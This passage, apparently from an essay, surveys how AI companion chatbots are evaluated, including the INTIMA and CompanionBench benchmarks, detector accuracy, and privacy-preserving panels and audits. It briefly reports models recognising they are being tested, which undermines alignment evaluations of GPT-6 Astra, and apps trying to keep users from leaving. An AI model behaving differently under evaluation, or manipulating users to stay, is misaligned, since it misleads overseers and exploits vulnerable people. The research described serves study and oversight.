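Outside researchers have built tests that don't rely on a company's own guidelines. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, and classifies each model's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. These models predate Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's October 2025 changes, so the results can't show whether either worked. A reinforcing reply isn't always harmful, since an upset person may need warmth.

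*CompanionBench*, published in August 2026, is meant to distinguish real support from a display of warmth. It tests whether models in extended Chinese and English conversations challenge users at the right times, and whether they leave a problem unresolved when that is better than rushing to a solution. Leading models failed mainly on the substance of their support, which a grader that rewarded an affectionate tone would miss.

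In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) give models a psychological questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance in close relationships, then score the models' conversations in the role of friend or romantic partner on 11 measures of dialogue quality. The scores could help someone choose a good companion, but a companion that scored well could also be the hardest to leave.

The 2025 audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how apps respond when users say goodbye is still the most direct measurement of attempts to keep users from leaving, though the apps may have changed since.

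The accuracy of tests that count signs of harm in users' messages depends on the accuracy of the detector. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, three open-weights models looked for distress over how the AI played its role. When they flagged an example, they were right at least 79% of the time, but each missed more than a third of the true examples under every set-up. A company that relied on such a detector would undercount the harm. If the detector missed a larger share of cases in one group than in another, comparisons between the groups would also be wrong.

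### Testing vulnerable users without putting them on a list

Reporting harm separately for people with depression requires knowing who has depression. If OpenAI inferred this from everyone's chats, the safety test would create the sensitive profiles that earlier controls are meant to prevent. The inference would also be unreliable, since Sehgal and colleagues' classifier was often wrong about depression.

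Simulated users avoid this problem, because a researcher can give an invented person any condition without hurting anyone. They suit early testing, when a model may still be dangerous. But the researcher decides what the invented person likes and how they react, and a simulated user can't lose sleep or lose touch with real friends. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI says such awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show about GPT-6 Astra.

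Researchers can measure effects on real people by using a panel of consenting volunteers. The volunteers would fill in questionnaires about loneliness, depression and dependence, and a research institute would keep the answers away from the company. The institute should test only chatbot versions that have passed the simulations, watch for signs that volunteers are getting worse, and move people off a version that seems to be harming them. A panel will still miss people who are too ill or too distrustful to join, and those most attached to a chatbot may refuse to risk losing the version they know.

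Outside auditors with access to A/B results could study far more people. They could start without health information by checking how a rise in use is distributed across users. For example, usage records labelled with random codes would show whether the rise in engagement that Meta reported for its characters came from most users or a small minority. Heavy use doesn't prove harm, but a rise concentrated in a few people would be a good reason to investigate before release.

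The auditors would need the results for every version the company tested, including those it rejected. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the company had rejected a version for bringing fewer people back, even though it was better for users. They would also need the right to publish unfavourable results.

Panels and audits work best together. The company and the institute would label each volunteer's data with the same random code. The company would send the auditor the volunteer's assigned version and level of use, and the institute would send the questionnaire answers. The auditor would combine the data, report only group totals and delete the combined file on a fixed date. The company could then learn that a version harms people with depression without learning which volunteers have depression. The auditor would have to withhold totals for very small groups, because a result for three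 people could reveal who they are. For rare conditions, researchers might need to combine several trials before publishing results.
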